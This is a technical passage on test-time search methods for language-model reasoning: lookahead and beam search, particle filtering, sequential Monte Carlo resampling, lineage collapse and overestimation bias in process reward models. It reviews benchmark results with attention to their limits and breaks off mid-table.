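Rounding can also change the total number of extensions. At T = 0.2, the candidates would get 2, 1, 0 and 0, one fewer than the budget allows. The effect is small when B is large. Particle filtering starts from similar softmax probabilities but draws the survivors at random, so even D would sometimes continue.

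### Looking ahead before choosing

Lookahead search keeps the same selection rule but changes how candidates are scored. The generator continues each candidate for up to d more steps at temperature 0. The process reward model (PRM) then scores the text at the end of that continuation, and the system uses this score to rank the original candidate. Snell and colleagues describe lookahead search as a simplified form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method from board-game programs that explores moves by playing them out.

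Exact values already account for future steps, so looking ahead can help only if the PRM judges later text more accurately. Looking ahead also uses more compute. Snell and colleagues count a search with N candidates and d lookahead steps as N × (d + 1) answers, so a budget of 64 answers with d = 3 allows only 16 candidates.

### Predicting the best answer a prefix can lead to

The value of a prefix doesn't show how good its best continuation could be. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate this from the upper tail of the rewards. They assume that the highest rewards follow a normal distribution, so the expected best of n answers from one prefix is

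μ + σ × E(n)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal curve that fits the tail, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. E(1) is 0 and E(100) is about 2.5. Suppose one prefix has μ = 5 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 4 and σ = 2. The first is better for a single answer, 5 against 4. For the best of 100 answers, the second is better, at about 9.0 against 7.5.

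In the algorithm's first round, the generator writes K openings of 100 tokens each and completes every opening m times, and an outcome reward model scores the finished answers. The algorithm then fits a curve to the top tenth of the rewards for each opening, predicts which opening has the highest potential, and spends the rest of the budget on that opening in the second round. It needs no PRM because it scores only finished answers. The estimates are rough, though. For a budget of 1,000 answers, the formulas give seven or eight openings with about 66 completions each, so each curve is fitted to about seven rewards.

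Li and colleagues compared this method with best-of-N on three sets of competition problems, using Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, and it obtained higher rewards at every budget. Choosing the opening with the highest average reward did clearly worse than using the predicted tail. But they measured the reward model's scores rather than accuracy, and higher scores don't always mean more right answers. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives two totals for best-of-1,000 with the 7B model on AIME 2024, 247.1 and 337.9.

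### The experiments of 2024

The experiments that made step-level search popular used generators that wrote short solutions, and are now mainly of historical interest. Snell and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-S* on MATH-500 and trained their PRM on rollouts from the same model. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels had been easy to exploit, probably because a different model had written that data set's solutions.

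They compared beam search, lookahead search and best-of-N with budgets of up to 256 answers. For beam search they tried M = 4 and M = √N, and for lookahead search they tried one and three steps. All the methods, including the one they call best-of-N, chose the final answer by weighted voting. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget.

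Difficulty explained much of this pattern. Snell and colleagues generated 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the share of right answers. They then compared best-of-N with beam search at M = 4:

| Problems | What happened as the budget grew |
|---|---|
| Easiest two groups | Beam search got worse, best-of-N did not |
| Third and fourth groups | Beam search was consistently better |
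| Hardest group | Neither made much progress |

On easy problems, the generator often succeeds without the search, so the search can improve little and has more chances to favour text that scores well without being good. Some of the chosen solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. On harder problems, right answers were rare enough that the benefit of guiding the generator towards them outweighed this risk.

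Choosing the method and its settings by problem difficulty gave nearly the accuracy of best-of-64 with only 16 answers. This fourfold reduction does not count the 2,048 answers sampled to measure each problem's difficulty. Estimating difficulty from the PRM's average score instead of the known answers worked almost as well at small budgets, but needed the same 2,048 samples.

Hugging Face reproduced the approach with open models. With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, beam search with 4 candidates was as accurate as best-of-16, and with 16 candidates it matched best-of-256. With 32 candidates, it matched Llama-3.1-8B, a model eight times larger. Beam search again did worse than best-of-N on easy problems at large budgets, and sometimes worse than majority voting. DVTS was better than beam search on easy and medium problems when N was large, while beam search was better when N was small. Choosing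 the best method for each difficulty level and budget also let Llama-3.2-3B outperform the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The standard prompt format for Llama 3 also caused a problem. Each round sends the partial answers back to the generator, and the format removed the newlines at the end of each one. Without those newlines to mark the end of a step, the generator produced strange output.

Wu and colleagues tested REBASE on MATH-500 with a 34-billion-parameter PRM. Both methods in this table used weighted voting at the end:

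| Generator | Method | Answers | Computation (10¹⁴ operations) | % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Independent answers | 256 | 8.70 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.36 | 45.0 |
| Llemma-7B | Independent answers | 256 | 10.0 | 45.5 |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.48 | 46.8 |
| Llemma-34B | Independent answers | 64 | 12.1 | 46.7 |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 7.08 | 49.2 |

REBASE was more accurate with the two smaller generators while using less than a sixth of the computation. It gained on the harder problems, and the methods were about equal on the easiest two of the benchmark's five levels. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than independent sampling at every budget, partly because it left many solutions unfinished and so had fewer votes to count.

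The computation figures seem to cover only the generator. At the usual two operations per parameter for each token, they correspond to about 280 tokens per independent answer for both sizes of Llemma, which leaves no computation for the PRM. This doesn't change the comparison between REBASE and independent sampling much, since both needed the PRM's scores. But it makes the 7B generators appear to need less computation than they did, because each depended on a PRM about five times its size.

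These experiments also used only one scorer for each result. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that the best search method depends on the PRM as well as on the problem and the generator, because a PRM trained on another model's solutions often scores inaccurately.

### Does it still help models trained to reason at length?

Reasoning models can check their work and change direction within a single answer, so they already do some of what an external search does. In available tests, step-level search still improves their scores on hard competition mathematics, usually by a few points. These tests cover generators of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current models.

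MATH-500 is no longer a good benchmark for this question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from 2024, reached about 90 percent on it with the adjustable search described earlier, so stronger models have little room to improve. The newer tests mostly use AIME and HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

Wang and colleagues guided distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. The table sets the 1.5B result given earlier beside those for two larger generators, averaged over AIME and HMMT for 2024 and 2025:

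| Generator | Answers per problem | Majority voting (% right) | Guided search (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6 | 61.0 |

The gain was much smaller for the largest generator, and on AIME 2025 the search lowered its accuracy from 67.0 to 59.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scorer, which was trained on completions by the 1.5B model, was less suited to the larger model's reasoning. The smaller budget may also have contributed. For the 7B and 14B models, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of weighting the final votes, which accounted for more than half of the improvement at 1.5B.

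In other tests at 1.5B, the search's benefit depended on how blocks were scored and how the final answer was chosen. Choosing blocks at random, with the same weighted vote at the end, gave lower accuracy than choosing them by score. Guiding the search with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an older PRM trained on short solutions, raised the average only from 39.7 to 40.2 percent. The best setting was M = 2, milder than the M = 4 of the 2024 experiments. DVTS helped more as the budget grew. The search brought no clear benefit when the system returned the single top-scoring answer instead of taking a weighted vote.

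The most extensive evidence comes from *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, August 2026), which introduces a method called Gambit. Gambit runs 256 solutions at once. Every 200 tokens, it stops the 16 with the lowest average scores and starts one new branch from each of the 16 with the highest, while those 16 also continue. This replaces about 6 percent of the candidates at a time, whereas ordinary beam search with M = 4 drops 75 percent.

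The scorer is a small network that reads the generator's internal activations at the end of each step. Because its early scores are noisy, Gambit can copy a solution only after the solution reaches 12,000 tokens, and can copy a new branch only after that branch has grown by another 12,000. This limits how quickly one line of reasoning can spread.

Yang and colleagues picked a hard AIME problem to illustrate the potential gain. Of 64 independent solutions, 6.2 percent were right. When they paused the solutions midway and generated 64 continuations of the highest-scoring one, 87.5 percent were right. The effect across whole benchmarks was much smaller. The table averages their results over AIME 2025 and 2026, HMMT 2024 and 2025, and GPQA. "Pruning only" is an earlier method, STEP, which uses the same scorer but doesn't replace the solutions it stops.

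| Generator | Majority voting (% right) | Pruning only (% right) | Gambit (% right) | Tokens per question, voting and Gambit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.5 | 73.9 | 76.2 | 5.7 and 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 71.9 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 76.3 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 4.5 and 1.7 |

Adding new branches raised the averages by 2.3, 1.3 and 0.7 points over pruning alone. The gain over unweighted majority voting is larger, but part of it may come from Gambit's weighting of votes by score. Gambit also used at most about half as many tokens as independent sampling, because each new branch reuses the text before it.

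The largest gains were on HMMT 2024, where majority voting had the most room to improve. Accuracy rose from 50.8 to 65.0 percent for the 4B model and from 55.8 to 65.6 for the 8B model, but only from 56.7 to 58.3 for the 14B model. On GPQA, the gains over majority voting were between 0.8 and 2.0 points. The results include several ties with the pruning methods and one small loss, on GPQA with the 8B model, although Yang and colleagues write that Gambit "strictly dominates" the alternatives. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem accounts for 3.3 points.

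The larger gains on harder sets are consistent with *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which argues that beam search is most promising for long chains of reasoning that rarely succeed. Neither Gambit nor the search by Wang and colleagues was tested on programming or open-ended writing.

Some evidence counts against PRM-guided search. Raschka, in a 2025 review of inference scaling, notes that the DeepSeek-R1 paper listed PRM-based methods and Monte Carlo tree search among its "unsuccessful attempts". Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, cite several studies in which PRM-guided search did worse than best-of-N. They propose keeping candidates that score well and also differ from one another. This improved PRM-guided search by an average of 17 to 35 percent and gave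 the best results in 14 of 16 settings, with no change to the generator or the PRM. Large beams can contribute to the problem, because the more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the scorer has overrated. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) examines this bias.

The case for step-level search remains stronger for small models that write short solutions. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-guided beam search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of mathematics problems. The choice of PRM still matters a lot. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen3-1.7B generated the steps, and the search kept four candidates at each pause and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways. With 12 extensions, the paper's own PRM beat one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9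 percent on both MATH-500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. A PRM trained on automatically generated step labels did substantially worse than either, and its results varied more with the number of extensions.

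## Resampling at random: particle filtering and sequential Monte Carlo

Beam search never goes back to a candidate it has dropped, so one bad score can make it lose the right answer. Particle filtering chooses which candidates to keep at random, so a low score doesn't rule a candidate out.

In *Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning*, Xu reports a case where a process reward model (PRM) gave 0.9453 to the first step of a wrong solution and 0.5156 to the first step of a right one. A beam search that keeps one of the two would extend only the wrong solution. A particle filter that draws two survivors with replacement, in proportion to the scores, would keep the right solution 58 percent of the time.

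Xu compares the PRM to a ship's noisy position sensor. In a simulation of a moving target, a filter with 500 particles had an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.76 for the raw sensor readings. But the comparison makes PRMs look better than they are, because random sensor errors partly cancel over many readings, while a PRM scores mostly the same text at every pause and can make the same mistake each time.

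### Extend, weight, resample, reset

Particle filtering belongs to a family of methods called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). A particle is a partial completion together with a weight, which determines how much the particle counts. The full loop looks like this:

```
start with N empty answers, each with weight 1
repeat until all N answers are finished:
    extend:    the generator adds one step to each answer
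    weight:    multiply each weight by
               V(new prefix) / V(old prefix)
    if a few answers hold most of the weight:
        resample:  draw N answers with replacement,
                   in proportion to their weights
        reset:     set every weight back to 1
return one answer, drawn in proportion to the final weights
```

The reset prevents double counting. After resampling, a strong partial completion has more copies, so its higher weight has already had its effect.

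### Why the weight is a ratio

SMC aims to sample from the tilted distribution, π(answer) × r(answer) / Z. The share of this distribution that begins with a given prefix is π(prefix) × V(prefix) / Z, because V is the average reward over everything the generator might write next. This share is the target for the particles at each pause. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, give the general rule for updating a weight:

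factor = target(new prefix) / [target(old prefix) × probability of proposing the step]

Here the generator proposes the step, so its probabilities cancel:

factor = π(old prefix) × π(step) × V(new prefix) / [π(old prefix) × V(old prefix) × π(step)] = V(new prefix) / V(old prefix)

Multiplying these factors over a whole answer cancels all the intermediate values as well. Suppose the generator answers a question correctly half the time, so the value before the first step is 0.5. Two solutions both end in a right answer, with reward 1. One has values of 0.9 and 0.6 along the way, and the other has 0.3 and 0.6. Their final weights are

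(0.9 / 0.5) × (0.6 / 0.9) × (1 / 0.6) = 2

(0.3 / 0.5) × (0.6 / 0.3) × (1 / 0.6) = 2

Both equal the final reward divided by the starting value, which is the same for every answer to the question. A wrong answer ends with weight 0.

Resampling doesn't change this balance on average. If the system resamples at the first pause, the solution with value 0.9 gets three times as many copies as the one with 0.3. At the next pause, the first solution's factor is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and the second's is 0.6/0.3 = 2, which is three times as large. This cancels the second solution's earlier disadvantage, provided at least one copy of it survived the first draw.

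### Drawing the survivors

The four candidates from the beam search example have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. After the first step, their weights are proportional to these values because they all started from the same prompt. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.43, 0.38, 0.14 and 0.05.

Multinomial resampling makes N independent draws with these probabilities. On average, A gets 1.7 copies, B 1.5, C 0.6 and D 0.2, but the actual numbers vary a lot. The chance that all four draws miss A, the best candidate, is (1 − 0.43)^4, or 11 percent.

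Systematic resampling reduces this variation by using a single random number. It lays the weights end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point u between 0 and 1/N, and takes the candidates at u, u + 1/N, u + 2/N and so on. With u = 0.10, the points are 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, which select A twice, B once and C once. With u = 0.22, they select A once, B twice and D once. A's expected number of copies is 1.7, so it always gets one or two and can no longer disappear, while D survives 19 percent of the time.

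Every draw adds some chance variation, so many systems resample only when the weights have become very unequal. They measure this with the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Four equal weights give an ESS of 4, and the ESS falls towards 1 as one weight comes to dominate. The four candidates have an ESS of 2.1² / 1.55 = 2.85. A common rule is to resample when the ESS falls below N/2, which is 2 here, so the system would extend all four candidates and carry their weights forward. But a quarter of the next step's computation would then go to D, which holds only 5 percent of the weight.

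### From scores to weights

The ratio rule assumes that the scores are values. The pseudocode for the best-known particle filter for reasoning, in *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025), instead applies the softmax described earlier to the current scores, without dividing by the previous ones.

High scores therefore count again at every pause. Suppose two solutions both turn out to be right, but one scores 0.9 at each of ten pauses and the other scores 0.7. The ratio rule makes them equally likely in the end, while a softmax at every pause favours the first by a factor of exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4.

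Puri and colleagues justify repeated scoring by choosing a different target. They treat each step as something the scorer either accepts or rejects, and aim to sample answers in which every step is accepted. The probability that every step is accepted is the product of the step scores. This makes sense if each score is the chance that one more step is correct, but if each score covers the whole prefix, the product counts early steps many times. In their tests, the best results came from scoring the whole prefix at once, which causes the most repetition.

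The conversion from scores to probabilities also affects how likely a low-scoring candidate is to survive resampling. This table shows three ways to convert the same four scores. The last column assumes that the scores are exact values and that, after one resampling, the generator finishes without further selection. Under the same assumptions, beam search gave 3.4 right answers and no selection gave 2.1.

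| Conversion | A (0.9) | B (0.8) | C (0.3) | D (0.1) | ESS | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the score | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.85 | 3.0 |
| Softmax of the score | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 2.5 |
| Softmax of the log-odds | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 3.4 |

The log-odds of a score s are log(s / (1 − s)), so the last row weights candidates by their odds. It selects almost as strictly as beam search. In Xu's example, the right solution would survive 63 percent of the time with a softmax of the raw scores, but only 11 percent of the time with log-odds.

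It isn't clear which conversion produced the published results. The main text of *Rollout Roulette* multiplies each score by the previous weight before the softmax, while the pseudocode uses the current score alone. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *Rollout Roulette*, describes the same softmax and adds a correction that starts only when the ESS falls to N/2 or below. With scores between 0 and 1, one softmax weight can be at most e ≈ 2.72 times another, so the ESS would stay above 0.78N and the correction would never start. The program used for that paper therefore probably spreads the scores out more, for example by using log-odds, or accumulates weights over several pauses.

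### How it compares with beam search

Puri and colleagues tested their filter on generators from 2024, with a budget of 32 answers per problem. The filter and every other method that needed a scorer used the same process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The filter returned the finished answer with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
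|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (greedy) | 54.4 | 70.0 | 79.6 |
| Majority voting | 61.0 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Weighted best-of-N | 69.2 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| Beam search | 76.2 | 83.0 | 86.9 |
| Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) | 76.6 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Particle filtering | 79.3 | 84.6 | 87.7 |

These figures are the percentages of MATH-500 problems answered correctly. Particle filtering scored highest with all three generators, but its lead over beam search shrank from 3.1 points with the weakest generator to 0.8 with the strongest, a difference of four problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, it solved 6, 7 and 10 of the 30 problems with the three generators, compared with 5, 4 and 7 for beam search.

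With 64 answers per problem, the filter raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.9 to 74.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.8 to 59.6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. Greedy decoding is the only baseline for these two results, so they show the combined effect of the PRM and the extra computation.

The paper's best-known claim, that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times better than search, is based on the budgets needed for equal accuracy. To match the accuracy that particle filtering reached with 8 answers, DVTS needed 32 with Llama-3.2-1B and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B. Puri and colleagues call DVTS the next best competitor, but in the table above, beam search did better than DVTS with both math-trained generators, so the factor of 4 to 16 doesn't apply to plain beam search.

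The filter also did best on two sets of questions outside mathematics, although the PRM was trained mainly on mathematical reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 84.2 percent on 325 chemistry questions, compared with 80.5 for beam search and 80.9 for best-of-N. On 150 questions about financial documents, it scored 70.3 percent, compared with 67.3 for beam search and 68.7 for majority voting, although its lead over majority voting amounts to only two or three questions.

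Giannone and colleagues also compared the two methods, using two Qwen2.5 generators on four sets of mathematics problems. The standard particle filter beat beam search in four of the eight cases, lost in three and tied in one. Each case used 128 problems, and most of the differences were small. Across the two papers, random resampling usually seems a little better than beam search with the same PRM, but not reliably so.

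### Repeating the filter

A system can use more compute by adding particles, running several filters in parallel, or running several in sequence. Particle Gibbs runs them in sequence. After each run, it draws one finished answer as a reference and includes it in the next run. The new run can copy any part of the reference but can't delete it, so a good solution stays available once found.

In Puri and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.2-1B, this was not clearly better than a single run with the same total budget, and settings with more particles and fewer runs usually did better. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four runs of 16 particles reached 87.2 percent on MATH-500, while the single run of 32 particles in the table above reached 87.7 percent with half the budget.

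On 100 problems, several parallel filters of 16 particles each scaled better overall than one large filter, probably for the same reason that separate subtrees help in DVTS.

### Learned twists and steering

A score based only on the prefix may not reflect how the rest of the completion will turn out. In the SMC literature, a function that adjusts the intermediate targets to account for the future is called a twist. The best possible twist is the value, so a PRM trained on rollouts is an approximate twist.

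Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained neural networks as twists in 2024. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues say that work covered controlling toxicity, writing reviews with a given sentiment, and filling in missing text. In the same year, Feng and colleagues applied twisted SMC to mathematical reasoning. Puri and colleagues say the method used by Feng and colleagues needs a checker that knows the right answers and trains the generator and the value function together. Using an existing PRM avoids this work.

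Puri and colleagues also report 75.4 percent on MATH-500 with DeepSeekMath-7B and 128 samples, 14.6 points more than Feng and colleagues with fewer than half as many samples. This comparison doesn't isolate the sampling method, because the two systems used different scorers. The figures also come from separate papers, since Feng and colleagues released no code.

SMC steering, which Lew and colleagues proposed in 2023, scores a partial completion using only the text written so far. One of their tests is to generate text that is probable under two prompts at once. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* repeats this test with GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The simple approach multiplies the next-token probabilities from the two prompts and rescales the products at every token. This favours endings such as "a great guy", because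 "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, whereas multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favours "Carl Sagan".

The paper tested which result was closer to the intention by scoring 200 completions with a single prompt that asks for a favourite "physicist and author". The correlation with those scores was 0.96 for the whole-completion method and 0.09 for the token-by-token one. SMC weights correct for this difference, just as they do when a grammar blocks tokens.

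### Replacing copies with new text

Resampling leaves several identical copies of the same text, which differ only in what the generator adds later. A rejuvenation move changes some of the copies straight away. The system goes back to the start of a copy's latest block, has the generator write a new version, and decides at random whether to accept it. If the generator writes both versions at its normal settings, the acceptance probability is

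min(1, V(new version) / V(old version))

Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a new version with value 0.5 always replaces an old one with value 0.2, while a proposed change from 0.5 to 0.2 succeeds 40 percent of the time. The rule accepts some lower-value versions so that, over many moves, the particles still follow the target distribution.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues combined these moves with a particle filter in April 2026. They used 16 particles, with blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science and 64 tokens for programming. The filter weights each block by its reward. After resampling, it tries twice to replace the latest block of each low-reward copy. The generator writes two short continuations of the old and new versions, and the system scores these continuations to estimate each version's value. This lookahead takes a lot of computation, so they use it only for low-reward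 copies.

The table shows the percentage of right answers for the plain filter and for the full method, with the same number of particles and the same reward:

| Generator | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 → 79.0 | 78.7 → 87.8 | 32.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6 → 78.2 | 75.0 → 85.4 | 38.4 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6 → 60.4 | 62.8 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 42.4 |

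The full method writes more text per particle, so extra computation could explain part of the gain, but a test on 82 programming tasks suggests it is unlikely to explain all of it. The plain filter levelled off at about 73 percent as the number of particles grew, while the full method kept improving and reached 94 percent at about 144,000 tokens per task. The programming results depend on a reward that runs unit tests, and many users have no tests for the program they want written.

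Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit the lookahead for the improvement, but their comparison removes the lookahead and the moves together, so it can't show how much each contributes. The method also isn't exact sampling, because the moves have a different target distribution from the resampling and the system applies them only to low-scoring copies. This may not matter if the goal is only to get a right answer.

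### When all the particles share an ancestor

The copies also cause a longer-term problem. Two particles belong to the same lineage if they descend from the same first step. Resampling can reduce the number of lineages but never increase it. Once only one lineage remains, all the particles share the same first step, as in the beam search example.

The ESS doesn't detect this. After standard resampling all the weights are equal, so the ESS returns to its maximum even if every particle is a copy of the same text. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) calculate how much one round of multinomial resampling loses by chance alone. If N particles from N different lineages all have equal weights, the expected number of surviving lineages is

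N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N)

When 16 particles have equal weights, multinomial resampling keeps an average of 10.3 distinct particles, so more than a third of the lineages disappear. Systematic resampling would keep all 16, since each particle's expected number of copies is exactly one.

The loss is faster with unequal weights. Ahmadi and colleagues counted the surviving lineages in an existing SMC method for diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. On GSM8K, an average of 5.2 of the 16 lineages survived with LLaDA-1.5. Only 1.1 survived with Dream-7B, so nearly all of its final particles descended from the same initial particle.

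For reasoning problems, overconfident scores make early collapse more likely. Like Park and colleagues, Giannone and colleagues found that the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions were consistently too high. They argue that early scores should be low and close together, since the first steps contain little evidence about the final answer. Large differences at this stage lead the filter to copy a few candidates many times before there is good evidence that they are better.

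On AIME 2025, runs with a higher ESS had higher accuracy. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. On easier problems, for example, most candidates may receive similar high scores, which would raise both the ESS and the accuracy.

### Flattening the weights early on

Giannone and colleagues' remedy, Entropic Particle Filtering, raises the temperature of the softmax when the weights become too unequal:

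temperature = (N / ESS) × (1 − t/T)

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is the total. A higher temperature brings the weights closer together. The method applies the temperature only in the first half of the steps, and only when the ESS is at or below N/2. Within these limits the temperature is always at least 1, so the correction never spreads the weights further apart.

For the four candidates with log-odds weights, the ESS is 1.89 and N/ESS is 2.12. A tenth of the way through the solution, the temperature is 1.91, and the weights change as follows:

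| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

C is now three times as likely to survive any single draw. The method also uses systematic resampling, which reduces accidental losses.

An optional addition, Look-ahead Modulation, has the generator write one more step for each particle before resampling. The PRM scores this step, and the system multiplies the particle's weight by the score, then discards the step. A particle that starts well but has a poor next step therefore loses weight before the system copies it. Look-ahead roughly doubles the amount of writing and scoring at each pause where the system uses it.

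These are the results without lookahead, on 128 problems per set. DeepMath and Omni-MATH are collections of harder problems.

| Generator and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | DeepMath | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, beam search | 91.4 | 62.5 | 21.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, particle filtering | 93.8 | 60.2 | 22.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Entropic Particle Filtering | 93.8 | 66.4 | 25.0 | 10.2 |
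| Qwen2.5-7B, beam search | 96.2 | 66.4 | 32.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, particle filtering | 96.2 | 70.3 | 34.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Entropic Particle Filtering | 95.8 | 71.1 | 35.9 | 10.9 |

The entropic version beat the standard filter in six of the eight cases. The largest gain was eight problems, on MATH-500 with the smaller generator, and the other gains were between one and three problems. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but their direction is fairly consistent.

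Giannone and colleagues expected a larger benefit on AIME, where solutions have about ten times as many steps and the filter has more chances to collapse. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, the entropic filter beat the standard one at every number of particles, with and without lookahead. Across all their benchmarks, they report relative improvements of up to 50 percent. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and a small model solves few of them, so a large relative improvement can mean a few more correct answers.

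### Letting the survivors keep unequal weights

Standard resampling gives every survivor the same weight, so a candidate with a small weight must either receive a full share or disappear. Chopthin, a resampling rule that Gandy and Lau published in 2016, lets survivors keep unequal weights as long as the largest is at most η times the smallest. It chooses a threshold a and treats each weight w in one of three ways:

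| Weight | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below a | The particle survives with probability w/a and then has weight a |
| From a to ηa/2 | The particle continues unchanged |
| ηa/2 or more | The rule splits the particle into copies that share its weight |

The threshold is the value that makes the expected number of survivors equal N. With η = 5.83 and the log-odds weights above, a is 0.092. C then survives 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent under systematic resampling, and D survives 9 percent instead of 3. If C survives, its weight rises from 0.032 to 0.092, still far below the equal share of 0.25. Its average weight after the draw is 0.34 × 0.092 ≈ 0.032, the same as before, so the rule doesn't change the target distribution.

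Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, compared this rule with systematic resampling on three generators and five benchmarks. Their filter uses no reward model. Its target is the square of the generator's probability for the whole answer, which favours answers that were already likely. They first measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the 32 final answers is right. Chopthin raised coverage in 13 of the 15 pairings of generator and benchmark.

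Higher coverage helps only if the system then picks the right answer. When Ahmadi and colleagues drew one answer in proportion to the final weights, Chopthin often made little difference, because the lineages it saves have low weights. A majority vote that counts identical solutions only once worked better. When both methods used this vote, Chopthin was more accurate than systematic resampling in nine cases, equally accurate in two and less accurate in four.

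The largest reported gain is 10.6 points, for Qwen3-4B on GPQA science questions, from 29.8 to 40.4 percent. The new vote and the new resampling rule each added 4.5 points when used alone. But one ordinary answer from the same generator, with no filter, was right 39.9 percent of the time, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy that the original filter had lost. On AIME, the same generator scored 18.9 percent with one ordinary answer and 15.6 percent with the full method.

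Chopthin can't do much for a particle whose weight is already close to zero. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi and colleagues therefore raise every weight to at least 1/N of the largest before resampling. This shifts the target distribution towards candidates that the scorer rated poorly. On GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5, the two changes together increased the number of surviving lineages from 5.2 to 10.0 out of 16.

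Across two diffusion models and several math and programming benchmarks, coverage rose in all 12 cases, by 1.8 to 25.6 points. Accuracy rose in 11 of them, by up to 7.9 points with LLaDA-1.5 and 18.3 with Dream-7B, the model that had kept only one lineage. Coverage still improved when the weights came from a PRM instead of the model's own confidence. Better scores and gentler resampling therefore seem to solve different problems, at least for these models.

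## What errors in the scorer do to the search

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prefixes tends to keep overrated ones. Suppose 16 prefixes all have a true value of 0.5, and the scorer adds a random error to each, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the 16 scores is then about 0.68 on average. With 256 prefixes, it is about 0.78. Researchers call this overestimation bias.

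### How many candidates are too many

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* turns this bias into a limit on the number of candidates. It assumes that one of n candidates is correct and that the others are all equally wrong. D is the difference in true quality, and s is the standard deviation of the scorer's noise. The highest score among the n − 1 wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by about

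s × √(2 log(n − 1))

The correct candidate gets no such bonus on average, because it is a single draw. The largest useful pool is the one at which the bonus equals D:

n = 1 + exp(D² / 2s²)

In the paper's experiments, a beam search of width k keeps k candidates and extends each in k ways, so n = k².

| D/s | Largest useful pool | Largest useful k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
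| 3 | 91 | 9 |

By this formula, a small improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. The paper tests the idea on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters ran searches with k from 1 to 4, where k = 1 means a single answer with no selection. One scorer was the generator's own perplexity, and the other was a process reward model (PRM) trained on Math-Shepherd data. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

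| Generator | Scorer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
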